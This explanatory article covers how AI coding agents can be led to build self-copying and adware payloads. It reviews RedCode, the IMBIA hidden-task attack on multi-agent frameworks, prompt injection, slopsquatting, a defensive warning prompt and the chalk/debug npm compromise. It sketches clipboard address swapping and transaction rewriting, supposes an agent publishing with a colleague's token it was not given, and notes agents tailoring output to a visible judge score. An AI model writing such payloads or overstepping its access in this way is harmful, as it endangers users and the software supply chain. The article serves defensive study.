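# Self-spreading code and injected advertising in the output of AI coding agents, and the risk to the software supply chain

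## What are spreading and advertising payloads, and how do they get into agent-written code?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands, and install or publish software. Suppose someone asks one for a body mass index calculator. The agent writes a small program with two input boxes and a button, perhaps installs an existing component to draw the window, runs the program, and reports that it works. The calculator does work, and gives 22.9 for 70 kilograms and 1.75 metres.

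When the user presses the button, the same program could also open an advertising page in the browser, replace whatever the user last copied, or look for other programs on the disk and write a piece of itself into each. The arithmetic would still be correct. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculator to illustrate software that appears to meet a request while covertly doing harm, then tests whether agents will build such software when instructed to.

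The person who requested the calculator will probably check it by typing in a weight and a height. This tests only the part they asked for, so it cannot reveal anything else the code does. Automated tests mostly have the same weakness, because they compare a program's output with what a programmer expected, and programmers rarely write tests for behaviour they have not imagined.

A bad calculator program harms one person if it stays on one laptop, but programmers constantly reuse each other's work, so a small personal project can end up inside software that strangers run. A program's software supply chain is everything the finished program depends on, including its source code, the outside components it uses, the machines that build it and the accounts used to release it.

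### The payloads

A payload, as security researchers use the term, is the part of a program that does the harm, as distinct from the way it is delivered. Wang and colleagues list twelve hidden behaviours that an attacker might want in a program. Most are forms of theft, spying or extortion, and four concern copying and advertising.

The software spreads malicious snippets into other files, as a virus does. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a virus as something that replicates by inserting copies of itself into host programs or data files. According to one of the definitions collected in NIST's glossary entry *virus*, a virus cannot run by itself, so somebody has to run the infected program. In the calculator's case, the user starts it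 and the payload adds a copy of itself to a second program. Nothing further happens until someone opens that second program, when the copy looks for a third. On a programmer's machine, many of the available hosts are source files, which the programmer may later share with colleagues or publish.

Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) describe a worm as self-contained, meaning that it does not need a host program, and say it usually runs without any action by the user. They identify two kinds, one that spreads by exploiting a weakness in a network service and one that spreads by emailing itself. They do not mention worms that spread through package registries, but their definition is broad enough to include a program that finds the password to a publishing account and uses it to publish new copies of itself.

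Then there is adware, which Wang and colleagues divide into three behaviours. The software may force advertisements onto its own interface, so that a banner sits above the body-mass result. It may redirect the user to an advertising address, so that a button marked "healthy ranges" opens a shop. Or it may take over the clipboard, the short-term store that holds whatever a user last copied, and put an advertisement there; the user copies 22.9, pastes into a message to a doctor, and sends a sales pitch. (Software that only reads the clipboard and forwards its contents to an attacker counts as spyware in their scheme. The adware version writes to it.)

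Adware is hard to classify as a payload because plenty of respectable software carries advertisements. Several of the malware definitions that NIST gathers count "some forms of adware" as malicious code, but they don't specify which forms. Wang and colleagues emphasize words such as "forcibly" and "unauthorized", and specify a fraudulent purpose. That emphasis seems right. A developer who asks an agent for a free calculator with a banner has asked for an ordinary commercial product, and the banner's code might be identical to the code for a banner that nobody requested. So a scanner that reads only the program cannot always determine whether an advertisement is a payload. Someone also has to know what the developer asked for and what the program's users agreed to.

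The calculator only partly fits the definition of a Trojan horse, the traditional name for a program that looks harmless but hides a malicious purpose. Souppaya and Scarfone reserve the term for programs that do not replicate, which excludes a calculator that copies itself. Wang and colleagues use it more narrowly still, for software that steals data or contacts outside addresses. A payload's behaviour is a better guide than its category. Souppaya and Scarfone thought the classic categories had lost much of their use because most malware by then mixed several of them, and they advised organisations not to spend much time sorting incidents into types.

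### Malicious code and vulnerable code

A calculator can also be dangerous by accident. An agent might take a shortcut and have the program run whatever the user types into the weight box as code. This causes no trouble when the user types a number, but if the calculator is later put on a website, a stranger can type a command and the server will run it. This is a vulnerability, which NIST defines in its glossary entry *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. It does no harm until that happens, and it may never happen. A payload only needs the program to run, because harm is its purpose. One of NIST's definitions of malware covers software that someone has intentionally included or inserted in a system "for a harmful purpose".

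Vulnerabilities and malware also call for different responses. A vulnerability is usually fixed in a corrected version, which the software's publisher announces, and the flaw gets a public number (a CVE) and an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. GitHub (2022), which hosts much of the world's shared code, explained that malware typically falls outside this process because it is taken down instead, and began issuing its own advisories for malicious components after their removal. Because malware has no corrected version, the only remedy is to delete the component and find an alternative, so GitHub's warning service, Dependabot, proposes no update in such cases (*Advisory Database supports malware advisories*, 2022). Dependabot's malware alerts are now a separate category that a project has to switch on (GitHub, *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*, 2026).

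The distinction also matters when reading research on AI-written code. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of safety tests for coding agents, notes that earlier tests of code-writing models looked mainly for vulnerabilities, drawing on a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A model could do well on those tests by writing code without exploitable mistakes, and still write a working clipboard hijacker when asked.

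NIST's wording depends on intention, but with agent-written code it may be unclear whose intention counts. If a model inserts a fraudster's web address because that address appeared in its training data, neither the user nor the company that built the model meant any harm. The fraudster did, but may never have heard of the user or the company. It would be odd to call the result a mere vulnerability, since the address does exactly what the fraudster wants. So it makes sense to consider intention separately for each way a payload can arrive.

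### The parts of the supply chain

Most programs consist largely of other people's code, which comes in packages. npm's *About packages and modules* defines a JavaScript package as a file or folder with a description file attached, but for most purposes a package is reusable code that a programmer installs by name. The programmer's tool looks up that name in a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and downloads what it finds. If the calculator needs a package to work, the package is one of its dependencies. Packages have dependencies too, so a single install command can fetch code from many publishers the programmer has never heard of.

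Some packages come with install scripts, which are commands that run on the user's machine during installation, before anyone opens the program. They have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for a particular computer, but they also let a malicious package act immediately. npm ran these scripts automatically until version 12, released in July 2026, which runs them only if the user explicitly allows it, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) from GitHub, which owns npm. npm now lists the packages whose scripts it skipped, and by default each approval applies only to the version the user reviewed. The change does not affect code in the body of a package, which still runs when the calculator calls it.

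Changes to a shared project usually pass through a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code from one branch of a project into another. Colleagues can comment on it line by line and automated checks can run against it before anyone accepts it. A build server then turns the accepted source and its dependencies into the finished product. Finally, a person or automated job releases the product with a publishing credential, which is a password or token that lets its holder put out new versions under the project's name. Anyone who steals the credential can do the same. GitHub plans to stop npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) from publishing directly, starting around January 2027. These tokens will still be able to prepare a release, but a person will have to approve it.

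Attackers had exploited every one of these parts well before coding agents were in common use. *Supply chain threats*, part of the SLSA framework for protecting software against tampering, gives examples. At SushiSwap, a contractor with access to the code slipped in a change that sent cryptocurrency to himself; a second reviewer might have caught it. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into the build platform and added malicious behaviour during each build, so reading the source would not have revealed it. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that users downloaded directly. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version of it without changing the visible source code.

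Agents can now occupy these positions. A single agent may write the source, choose the dependencies, run the install command and open the pull request, and if it has a credential it can also publish. Existing frameworks for tracking code were built around people. SLSA defines source as material that persons directly authored or reviewed, treats it as the beginning of the chain, and does not trace anything earlier. Code that an agent wrote and no person read does not meet that definition but enters the chain anyway, and the records begin too late to show how a payload got into it.

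### Four origins

These payloads can get into agent-written code from four sources, which are worth distinguishing because a safeguard that works well against one may be useless against another.

Sometimes the user asks for the payload. Wang and colleagues call this the case of a malicious user with benign agents. For example, someone requests a calculator with a hidden advertising routine, intending to pass the program on. Because the user intends the harm, the user's own review of the code, which many products rely on as the last safeguard, does not protect the people who later run the program. The model can refuse, and the company operating the agent can watch for such requests. If both fail, code reviewers, registries and recipients have to catch the payload.

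In other cases the user is honest and an outsider supplies the harmful instruction or code. Agents read web pages, documentation and other people's files as they work, and an attacker can place text there that the agent follows as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection. An outsider may also build the harmful instructions into the agent itself. Wang and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies assemble a development system from specialist agents made elsewhere, and one of them arrives with malicious instructions in its profile. The user would object to the payload and could in principle find it by reading the code, but many of these systems are meant for people with little technical training, who would struggle to do so. Whoever maintains the infected page or supplies the specialist agent might notice sooner, as might software that monitors what the agent reads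 and does.

A payload can also arrive when nobody in the conversation, and nothing the agent has read, asks for it. The model may reproduce a scam endpoint, a web address that fraudsters run and that the program then contacts as if it were a legitimate service. Or the model may invent the name of a package that does not exist. At first this is harmless, because the installation fails with a visible error. But if an attacker notices that models tend to produce that name and registers a malicious package under it (a practice known as slopsquatting), the same command installs the malicious package without an error. In both cases, the fraudster or attacker needs no contact with the user or the agent, so inspecting the user's request or the pages the agent read will reveal nothing suspicious. Someone has to check the address or package itself. The user, a reviewer or the registry can do this,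 and the model's developer can check for bad addresses in training data.

Finally, an agent may take a harmful step because the step seems to serve its task. Guo and colleagues warn that agents operating directly on a computer could delete important files or leak sensitive information, and they designed their tests around dangers that exist without an outside attacker. Suppose the calculator's owner asks an agent to get a new version online, and the agent, unable to do it the approved way, finds a colleague's publishing token in a settings file and uses that. Nobody intends any harm, and the calculator's code may be clean, so a reviewer would approve it. The evidence is in the record of commands and the state of the systems the agent touched, and the people most likely to notice are those who watch the agent's activity or own the account it used. Guo and colleagues' scripts likewise inspect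 the machine after actions such as deleting a file, to see whether the file is still there.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. An agent that invents a package name and installs an attacker's package may then read further instructions inside it, turning a model's error into an outsider's attack. It is useful to sort such cases by how the harmful element first came in. If the agent installed a package because a web page told it to, the case belongs with planted instructions. A case where the agent invented the package name belongs with the model's errors, even though an outsider supplied the malicious code in both. Keeping the agent from obeying the web page could have prevented the first case but not the second, which involved no such page.

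## Do coding agents build these payloads when instructed to?

Coding agents have built these payloads when instructed to, though how often they do so varies a great deal with the model and the software around it. They have built them both when a user openly asked for the malware alone and when a user attached the malicious task to an ordinary job, such as the body mass index calculator.

### Open requests

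In 2024 Guo and colleagues tested how models respond to open requests to write malware, using RedCode-Gen, one half of their benchmark. The other half, RedCode-Exec, tests how agents respond to requests to run risky code. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests, twenty in each of eight categories. Adware and viruses have a category each, and worms share one with backdoors and botnets. The other five are trojans, ransomware, rootkits (which hide an intruder's presence on a machine), floods of traffic that knock a server offline, and a general "malware" category.

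Each request looks like a programming exercise. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and has to write the code. The description explicitly states the harmful parts. GPT-4 drafted the requests from real malware samples and human-written scenarios, and the researchers checked each batch by hand before generating the next.

GPT-4 also graded the answers, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a program that contained everything the description specified. A compiler checked whether the code ran, and VirusTotal separately checked whether antivirus vendors recognised it as malicious. The team tested nine models twice, first as plain language models and then as agents that could compile their code, read GPT-4's score and comments, and revise.

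Most of the models wrote the malware. As a plain model, GPT-4o refused 19.4% of the requests and scored 69.4% for accuracy, and GPT-4 refused only 13.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus of the time was the main exception and refused about 99%. All nine models refused less often and scored higher for accuracy as agents than as plain models. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell the most, from 87.5% to 30.6%. A model's refusal rate in chat can therefore be a poor guide to what it does once it has tools.

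Some of this may be an artefact of the set-up. The agents could see the judge's score while they revised, so they could tailor their output to the judge. A refusal also scored zero and the agent could then try again, which may explain part of the fall in refusals.

VirusTotal's antivirus scans flagged only a few answers, at most nine of the 160 from any model (5.6%). Guo and colleagues conclude that a large gap remained between malware written by models and by people. They may be right, but the test cannot rule out that the scans missed harmful programs because they were new. Antivirus products are best at recognising known malware.

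Each model's malware accuracy had a correlation of 0.448 with its score on HumanEval, an ordinary test of coding ability. This accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and with nine models it could easily be chance, so the relationship is weaker than the paper's description of it as moderate and almost strong suggests. Claude Opus, a strong coder, wrote almost no malware because it refused almost every request.

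### What developers reported in 2026

The models in that test are long out of date. Much of the public evidence about current models comes from system cards, in which developers report their own safety tests when they release a model.

Newer models do not always refuse more malicious requests than older ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (work that could serve either attack or defence) more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, in the coding tool Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. The ranking does not mean that Opus 5.5 usually complies with malicious requests, because the lowest refusal rate in the comparison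 could still be high.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. In Claude Code tests on cyber-related requests, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The two releases seem to reflect a trade-off between blocking malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. The code needed to test a system's defenses often resembles the code needed to break into it, so a model that refuses attackers will sometimes refuse defenders too.

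The low refusal rate is compatible with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic highlights, among other improvements, that the model is less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside the boundaries it has been given. Those improvements protect users from an agent that does more than they wanted, but an agent asked to write a clipboard hijacker can do so while staying entirely within its instructions.

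Customers also use the model with safeguards around it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, and has added a classifier (an automated filter) that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Neither measure is clearly suited to catching the calculator with hidden advertisements. A request for a calculator need not look like a cybersecurity task, and the payload may do nothing while the agent is building the program, because it acts later, on someone else's computer.

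OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations use jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusal training.

The comparison probably makes Astra look somewhat better than it should. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, some of them about cybersecurity, that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores are expected for those models, and that scores on such prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. To check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it was trained on, the company took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

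A malicious user can also try again after a refusal, which a fixed list does not test. In a second test, OpenAI let automated attackers adapt over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen its production traffic.

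None of these figures measures advertising or self-copying code separately. The closest OpenAI comes is in its *Safety overview* (2026), which gives fraud as one of two examples of harmful requests that Astra handles more safely when it works as an agent. The cyber safeguards are aimed mainly at people who want to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Forcing an advertisement onto a screen doesn't require anything that advanced. A model could become far more reluctant to help with hacking but stay just as willing to write adware, and the published figures wouldn't show the difference.

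### A malicious task inside an ordinary one

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues examined what happens when a harmful request is added to an ordinary job instead of being made openly. Their method, the Implicit Malicious Behavior Injection Attack (IMBIA), pairs a normal software request with a hidden task, which consists of a short summary, a longer description and some guidance on the code.

The researchers took a public collection of 1,200 normal requests, sorted into 40 subcategories, and drew one at random from each. They paired every drawn request with each of their twelve malicious behaviours, which makes 480 test cases. Three of the behaviours are adware, which covers advertising (120 cases), and one is self-replication (40 cases). The other eight are trojans, spyware and ransomware (320 cases).

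The systems tested were ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, frameworks in which several agents with different roles build a program together. ChatDev and MetaGPT always design first, then code, then test. AgentVerse recruits agents to suit the task and has them discuss it in rounds. In the main experiments, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The hidden task was either in a malicious user's request or in the profiles (standing job instructions) of compromised agents. Wang and colleagues tested seven combinations of compromised design, coding and testing agents on each framework. The headline rates come from whichever combination worked best, so they apply to an attacker who already knows which agents to compromise.

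An attack counted as successful if the finished software could carry out the malicious behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether it could, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of human evaluators on 407 working programs. GPT-4o and the human evaluators agreed 86.34% of the time on average. The programs came from GPT-3.5 because GPT-4o-mini had produced too few failed attacks to make a useful sample.

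Agreement ranged from 75.76% for redirects, the lowest of the twelve behaviours, to 97.20% for advertisements on the interface, the highest. It was 92.31% for the clipboard and 85.29% for self-replication. With about 34 programs per behaviour, the figure for redirects means roughly eight disputed programs. Redirects may be harder to judge because a button that opens a shop can be either an ordinary link or a payload. These percentages do not show which way the judge erred, so the true success rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

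A self-replication attempt counted as a success if the judge decided that the program could write its malicious snippet into other files. The experiment ended once the program was finished, so the researchers did not check whether any copies went on to copy themselves. They also did not release any of the software. The 93% success rate therefore measures how often the agents wrote such programs, not how often the code spread.

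### Results by framework

With a malicious user, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases on ChatDev, 71% on AgentVerse and 45% on MetaGPT. With compromised agents, MetaGPT went from the most resistant framework to the least. The attack succeeded there in 84% of cases, compared with 71% on ChatDev and 45% on AgentVerse.

Every case used the same model, so these differences must come from how the frameworks organise the work. Guo and colleagues had found similar differences on RedCode-Exec, where three agents built on the same small model, CodeLlama-7B, varied in how often they rejected risky code and how often they ran it. A model's safety results therefore may not hold for a product built on it.

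Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for each ranking. MetaGPT passes the user's request only to its first agent, while the other two frameworks broadcast it to the whole team. A hidden task in MetaGPT therefore reaches the coding agent only if it survives being rewritten as a plan. AgentVerse's advantage against compromised agents probably comes from its group discussions, which prevent one bad agent from controlling a whole phase of the work. Both explanations are plausible, but the three frameworks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to confirm either one. A direct test would change only the message routing in one framework and run the attack again.

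The hidden task did little damage to the visible program. The researchers used a standard measure of text similarity to compare the generated code with the ordinary request, and found that similarity did not fall significantly under attack.

The attack still succeeded in more than 54% of cases when the researchers supplied only the short summary of the hidden task. This result is better evidence than the full attack that such systems put malware within reach of people with little expertise. In the full attack, the malicious user supplies detailed guidance and even fragments of code, which already takes a good deal of knowledge, whereas a summary takes no skill to write.

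All of these rates pool the twelve behaviours, and three quarters of the cases involve something other than advertising. Still, a very high pooled rate limits how low the rate for any one kind of behaviour can be. On ChatDev with a malicious user, the unrounded rate of 92.9% leaves 34 failures among 480 cases. Even if all 34 were advertising cases, 86 of the 120 advertising cases would have succeeded, or 72%. For self-replication, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of only 6 successes out of 40, which is hardly informative. For MetaGPT and AgentVerse with a malicious user, the minimum is zero for both behaviours, because there were more failures than advertising cases. All of these minimums depend on the judge's verdicts.

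### Which agents an attacker needs

Compromised design agents were the least useful to the attacker on ChatDev and MetaGPT, even though the rest of the program follows from the design. On ChatDev, compromising only the design agents gave a success rate close to zero.

ChatDev's weakest point was its testing phase. Corrupting only the testing agents worked better than corrupting any other combination of ChatDev's agents, including larger ones. ChatDev's programmer works in the testing phase as well as the coding phase, so an attacker who controls testing controls an agent that can still change the program, and there is no later phase to undo the change.

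In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the coding agents were the most dangerous single group to corrupt, and the coding and testing agents were the most dangerous pair. Corrupting AgentVerse's design agents or its testing agents gave similar, lower rates. The most dangerous agents had access to the code near the end of the job, so a company that assembles a system from other people's agents has good reason to check those agents most closely. The experiment covers only payloads that agents write into a program, so it doesn't show how much harm a corrupt design agent could do by other means, such as choosing a bad dependency.

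Corrupting every agent was not the most effective attack on any of the three frameworks. On ChatDev, corrupting the coding agents as well as the testing agents lowered the success rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the testing agents keep the earlier phases' output in memory, and that enough accumulated harmful material can trigger the model's safety training. More generally, they think an agent with both an honest task and a secret one may waver between them. If they are right, corrupting more agents gives the attack more chances to succeed but also makes the model more likely to refuse.

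### Are more advanced models more vulnerable?

The researchers also ran the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with thirteen different models, and concluded that the more advanced ones were usually more vulnerable. The table gives their results as percentages. "Rejected" covers refusals and finished software that the judge found harmless. The "neither" column is 100 minus the first two columns, and presumably consists mostly of failed attempts. The quality score combines completeness, whether the program runs, and how well it matches the request.

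| Model | Attack succeeded | Rejected | Neither | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.601 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.493 |
| o3 | 81.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 0.412 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8 | 5.2 | 15.0 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 0.791 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 5.2 | 18.1 | 0.506 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 0.342 |
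| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 0.551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 0.573 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9 | 4.8 | 32.3 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 9.6 | 48.1 | 0.453 |

The three Llama models are the best evidence for the claim, because they belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Success rises from 42.3% for the smallest to 69.2% and then 78.3% for the largest. But the smallest model's rejection rate was 9.6%, slightly below the largest model's 11.7%. The big difference is in the "neither" column, which falls from 48.1% for the smallest model to 10.0% for the largest. The smallest model seems to have often gone along with the hidden task and then failed to make it work. If so, "vulnerable" is a slightly misleading word for what changes with size, because these small models are safe only when they fail at the task.

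Gemini and Claude also fit the claim, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scores above the lighter Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 above its predecessor. OpenAI's models fit it less well. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, has the highest success rate in the table, while o3, a far stronger reasoner, scores almost twelve points lower. Most of that gap matches o3's higher rejection rate, so the more advanced model seems to have been safer here.

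DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, also scores below DeepSeek-V3, but apparently for a different reason. R1's rejection rate is only 3.5 points higher, while its success rate is 9.4 points lower, and it has the worst quality score in the table. Much of its apparent resistance may come from producing software that did not work well in ChatDev.

Across all thirteen models, the quality score and the attack success rate correlate at only about 0.2. Competence and willingness both seem to matter, and they need not rise together. Guo and colleagues found the same tension in 2024. Stronger models rejected risky commands more often on RedCode-Exec but wrote more effective malware on RedCode-Gen.

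The table clearly shows that these models rarely refused the task. No rejection rate reached 20%, even with harmless output counted as a rejection. However, the newest models here date from 2025, and the experiment used only one framework and one scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic published refusal figures in 2026, but these come from different tests on different models, so they neither confirm the rates in the table nor show that the problem has gone away.

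### The defensive prompt

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called Adv-IMBIA, a written warning to agents to avoid unauthorised access to sensitive data, self-replication and the injection of harmful code. They add the warning to the agents' profiles to defend against a malicious user, and to the honest user's request to defend against compromised agents.

| Framework | Hidden task comes from | Success without warning (%) | Reduction (points) | Success with warning (%) |
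|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Malicious user | 93 | 73 | 20 |
| MetaGPT | Malicious user | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| AgentVerse | Malicious user | 71 | 49 | 22 |
| ChatDev | Compromised agents | 71 | 45 | 26 |
| MetaGPT | Compromised agents | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| AgentVerse | Compromised agents | 45 | 42 | 3 |

The researchers write the reductions with a percent sign, but they must be percentage points. On ChatDev with a malicious user, the rejection rate began at 1.7% and rose "by 72%". A rise of 72 points, to about 74%, fits the large fall in successful attacks, while a relative rise of 72%, to about 3%, is far too small. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction.

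A few sentences of warning prevented most of the attacks in five of the six settings. This suggests that the model could often recognise the hidden task as harmful once it had been told to look.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the warning works much better against malicious users than against compromised agents. The average reductions support this, at 54 points for malicious users and about 31 for compromised agents, but a good part of the difference comes from MetaGPT. On AgentVerse, the warning left only about 3% of attacks successful with compromised agents, compared with 22% with a malicious user. MetaGPT's routing, which kept a malicious user's instructions away from the coding agent, may explain why the warning failed there. If only the first agent receives the user's request, the compromised agent that writes the code may never see a warning attached to that request.

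The placement of the warning also affects how well it protects against a malicious user. The most effective single group to protect was the design agents in MetaGPT, the testing agents in ChatDev, and the coding agents in AgentVerse. The MetaGPT result makes sense if the user's request enters through the design agents. Protecting the right group worked nearly as well as protecting all the agents. The malicious-user figures in the table come from the best placement for each framework, and someone using a new framework would have to find that placement first.

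Such warnings may be less effective in practice. The experiment used the same attack with and without the warning, but a real attacker who knew about the warning could change the attack. Guo and colleagues found that safety-aware prompts had some effect in RedCode-Exec tests but left the attack success rate high. The warning in Adv-IMBIA also mentions self-replication, but it covers advertising only under the general category of harmful code. An agent might reasonably decide that a banner is not harmful, and the pooled results do not show how often that happened.

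The study also did not measure how the warning affects honest users. It measured software quality with and without the attack, and rejections and successes with and without the warning, but not the quality of innocent software built under the warning. Sonnet 5's extra refusals of legitimate work suggest that the warning may harm some honest users, such as developers who want a backup tool that copies files or a free app with a banner ad.

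The warning also has to be somewhere the attacker cannot remove it. A company that hosts a coding service controls the agents' profiles, so it can keep the warning there whatever a customer types. But a malicious user who runs the framework on a private machine can delete the warning from the profile.

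## How do advertisements, redirecting links and clipboard changes reach users?

All three advertising behaviours take little skill to program. Each uses a feature common in ordinary software, so its code mostly looks normal.

The body mass index calculator draws its window from a list of elements. To show an advertisement, the program adds an element with a picture and a link. The picture can be stored with the program, but advertisers will usually want the program to fetch it from a server at every start, so they can change the picture and count how many people see it. A new user has no reason to think the banner is out of place.

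Advertising networks commonly pay for views or clicks, and they send the money to the account identified in the code. In a legitimate free app, that account belongs to the developer. If someone else plants a banner in the app, that person collects the money, but users still complain to the developer.

Fetching the advertisement from a server also makes the program harder to review. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) describes packages that look clean in the registry but depend on files or servers that an attacker controls. When the attacker changes what those servers send, every installed copy can become malicious at once, without a new release. A banner poses a milder form of the same problem, because the server can later send something different from what the reviewer saw.

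A redirect also starts with an ordinary action. A program opens a web page by passing its address to the operating system, which hands it to the browser. A redirecting payload passes an address the user didn't choose, or one that immediately forwards the browser elsewhere. It may do this when the user clicks a button or without any click.

The money often comes from a referral code in the link's address, since many shops pay a commission to whoever sent them a customer. If the user would have gone to that shop anyway, the shop pays the payload's owner for a referral that never took place, though the user may lose only a few seconds. A redirect can also steal from the user directly if it leads to a page that imitates a bank or a login form and the user fills it in.

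Clipboard changes are less visible than advertisements or redirecting links. Programs on a desktop computer generally share one clipboard, and a program can usually write to it without asking the user. Nothing on the screen changes when it does, so users find out only if they look at what they have pasted. This is a poor way to advertise, because most people who notice a sales pitch in place of what they copied will delete it.

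Changing the clipboard is far more profitable when the new text resembles the original. A cryptocurrency address is a long string of apparently random characters, which hardly anyone types by hand or checks to the end. A malicious program can wait until the user copies an address, then replace it with the attacker's. The user pastes it, sees a long string as expected, and approves a payment that no bank can reverse.

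The code of a program that puts advertising on the clipboard may differ from the code of one that uses the clipboard to steal only in what it writes there and when. "Adware" is therefore a misleadingly mild label for a program that changes the clipboard without being asked. Reviewers should probably treat such a program as a serious problem even if it currently writes only a slogan.

### The chalk and debug compromise

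On 8 September 2025, attackers added malicious code to some of the most widely used packages on npm, including chalk, which colours terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. The code replaced payment addresses inside web pages and in the transactions those pages prepared. It did not use the clipboard, so it could redirect a payment even if the user never copied anything.

People carried out this attack, not a coding agent. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Josh Junon, who helped maintain the packages, received an email telling him to update his two-factor authentication. The link led to an imitation of npm's login page, which captured his password and one-time code. The attackers used these to log in as Junon, then changed the email address on his account and added malicious code to at least 18 packages.

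Even a package for colouring text can affect users' money, because its code can run in their browsers. When developers build a website, their tools often combine the site's own code with its dependencies into files that each visitor's browser downloads. In the browser, a dependency's code can generally do whatever the site's own code can, including replacing the functions that the page uses to communicate with servers.

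*Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the malicious code placed itself between the page and both the network and the user's browser wallet. A browser wallet is software that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency and asks them to sign each transaction. The code looked for addresses in six currencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, and replaced them with the attackers' own. It chose replacements that resembled the originals, so the page still looked roughly normal.

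The substitution happened before the user signed. The signature was therefore genuine, and the user had authorised a payment to the wrong person.

fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025), a programmer's analysis from the same day, gives more detail. On the network side, the code altered only the replies that a page received, not the requests it sent. If a page asked its server where to send a payment, the answer arrived with the attackers' address in it. On the wallet side, the code checked twice a second, up to fifty times, whether the user had connected an Ethereum wallet. If so, it began altering transactions.

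In a simple transfer, the code changed the recipient but not the amount, so a user who checked the amount would have found it correct. The code also altered approvals, which are standing permissions for another party to withdraw tokens up to a limit. It changed the party and raised the limit to the maximum, which could let the attackers take all the victim's tokens of that kind instead of a single payment. There was a section for Solana, another currency, but the blog's author was not sure that it would have worked.

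In *We Got Lucky*, Eriksen (2025), a researcher at Aikido, the security company that alerted Junon, puts the packages' combined downloads at around 2.6 billion a week. He also cites an estimate by another security company, JFrog, that people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions about 2.6 million times. Wiz found at least one of the targeted packages in 99% of the cloud environments in its data before the attack, and the malicious code in at least 10% afterwards.

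The 10% figure may reflect a somewhat longer exposure than the two-hour window to which Wiz attributes it, from 13:16 to about 15:15 UTC. According to KrebsOnSecurity, 15:15 is when Junon replied to Aikido's warning, and his reply did not itself remove any packages. At 17:11, fasterthanli.me recorded that npm's website was still showing the malicious code in one of them. Junon could do little about it because he was locked out of his account for nearly twelve hours, according to Eriksen, who interviewed him.

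The thieves seem to have made very little. Arkham (2025), a company that tracks cryptocurrency, found $505 in the attacker's address the next day, and some of that may have been joke currencies sent by strangers. The total stolen may be higher, because this is the balance at one address and fasterthanli.me found that the code used many. Still, Wiz also describes the reported thefts as minimal, and considers the main harm to be the hours companies spent checking whether they were affected.

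The attackers could steal only if a website that handled cryptocurrency installed a malicious version, included it in the code that runs in browsers, and published the result. A visitor then had to make a payment while that version was live. On a server or a developer's own machine, the code had nothing to steal. Wiz's 10% is the share of environments where the code was present, and in most of them it probably never encountered a payment.

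Eriksen and Junon both attribute the small losses to the attackers' narrow aim. The packages also run on company servers and build machines, where a different payload could have stolen passwords or encrypted files. This seems right, so the $505 is a poor guide to what the same access could do next time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for Axios and Other npm Supply Chain Attacks* reports that on 29 July 2026 AWS attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. AWS based this on servers, methods and reused code that connect the attack with others. None of this evidence indicates that a coding agent carried out the attack.

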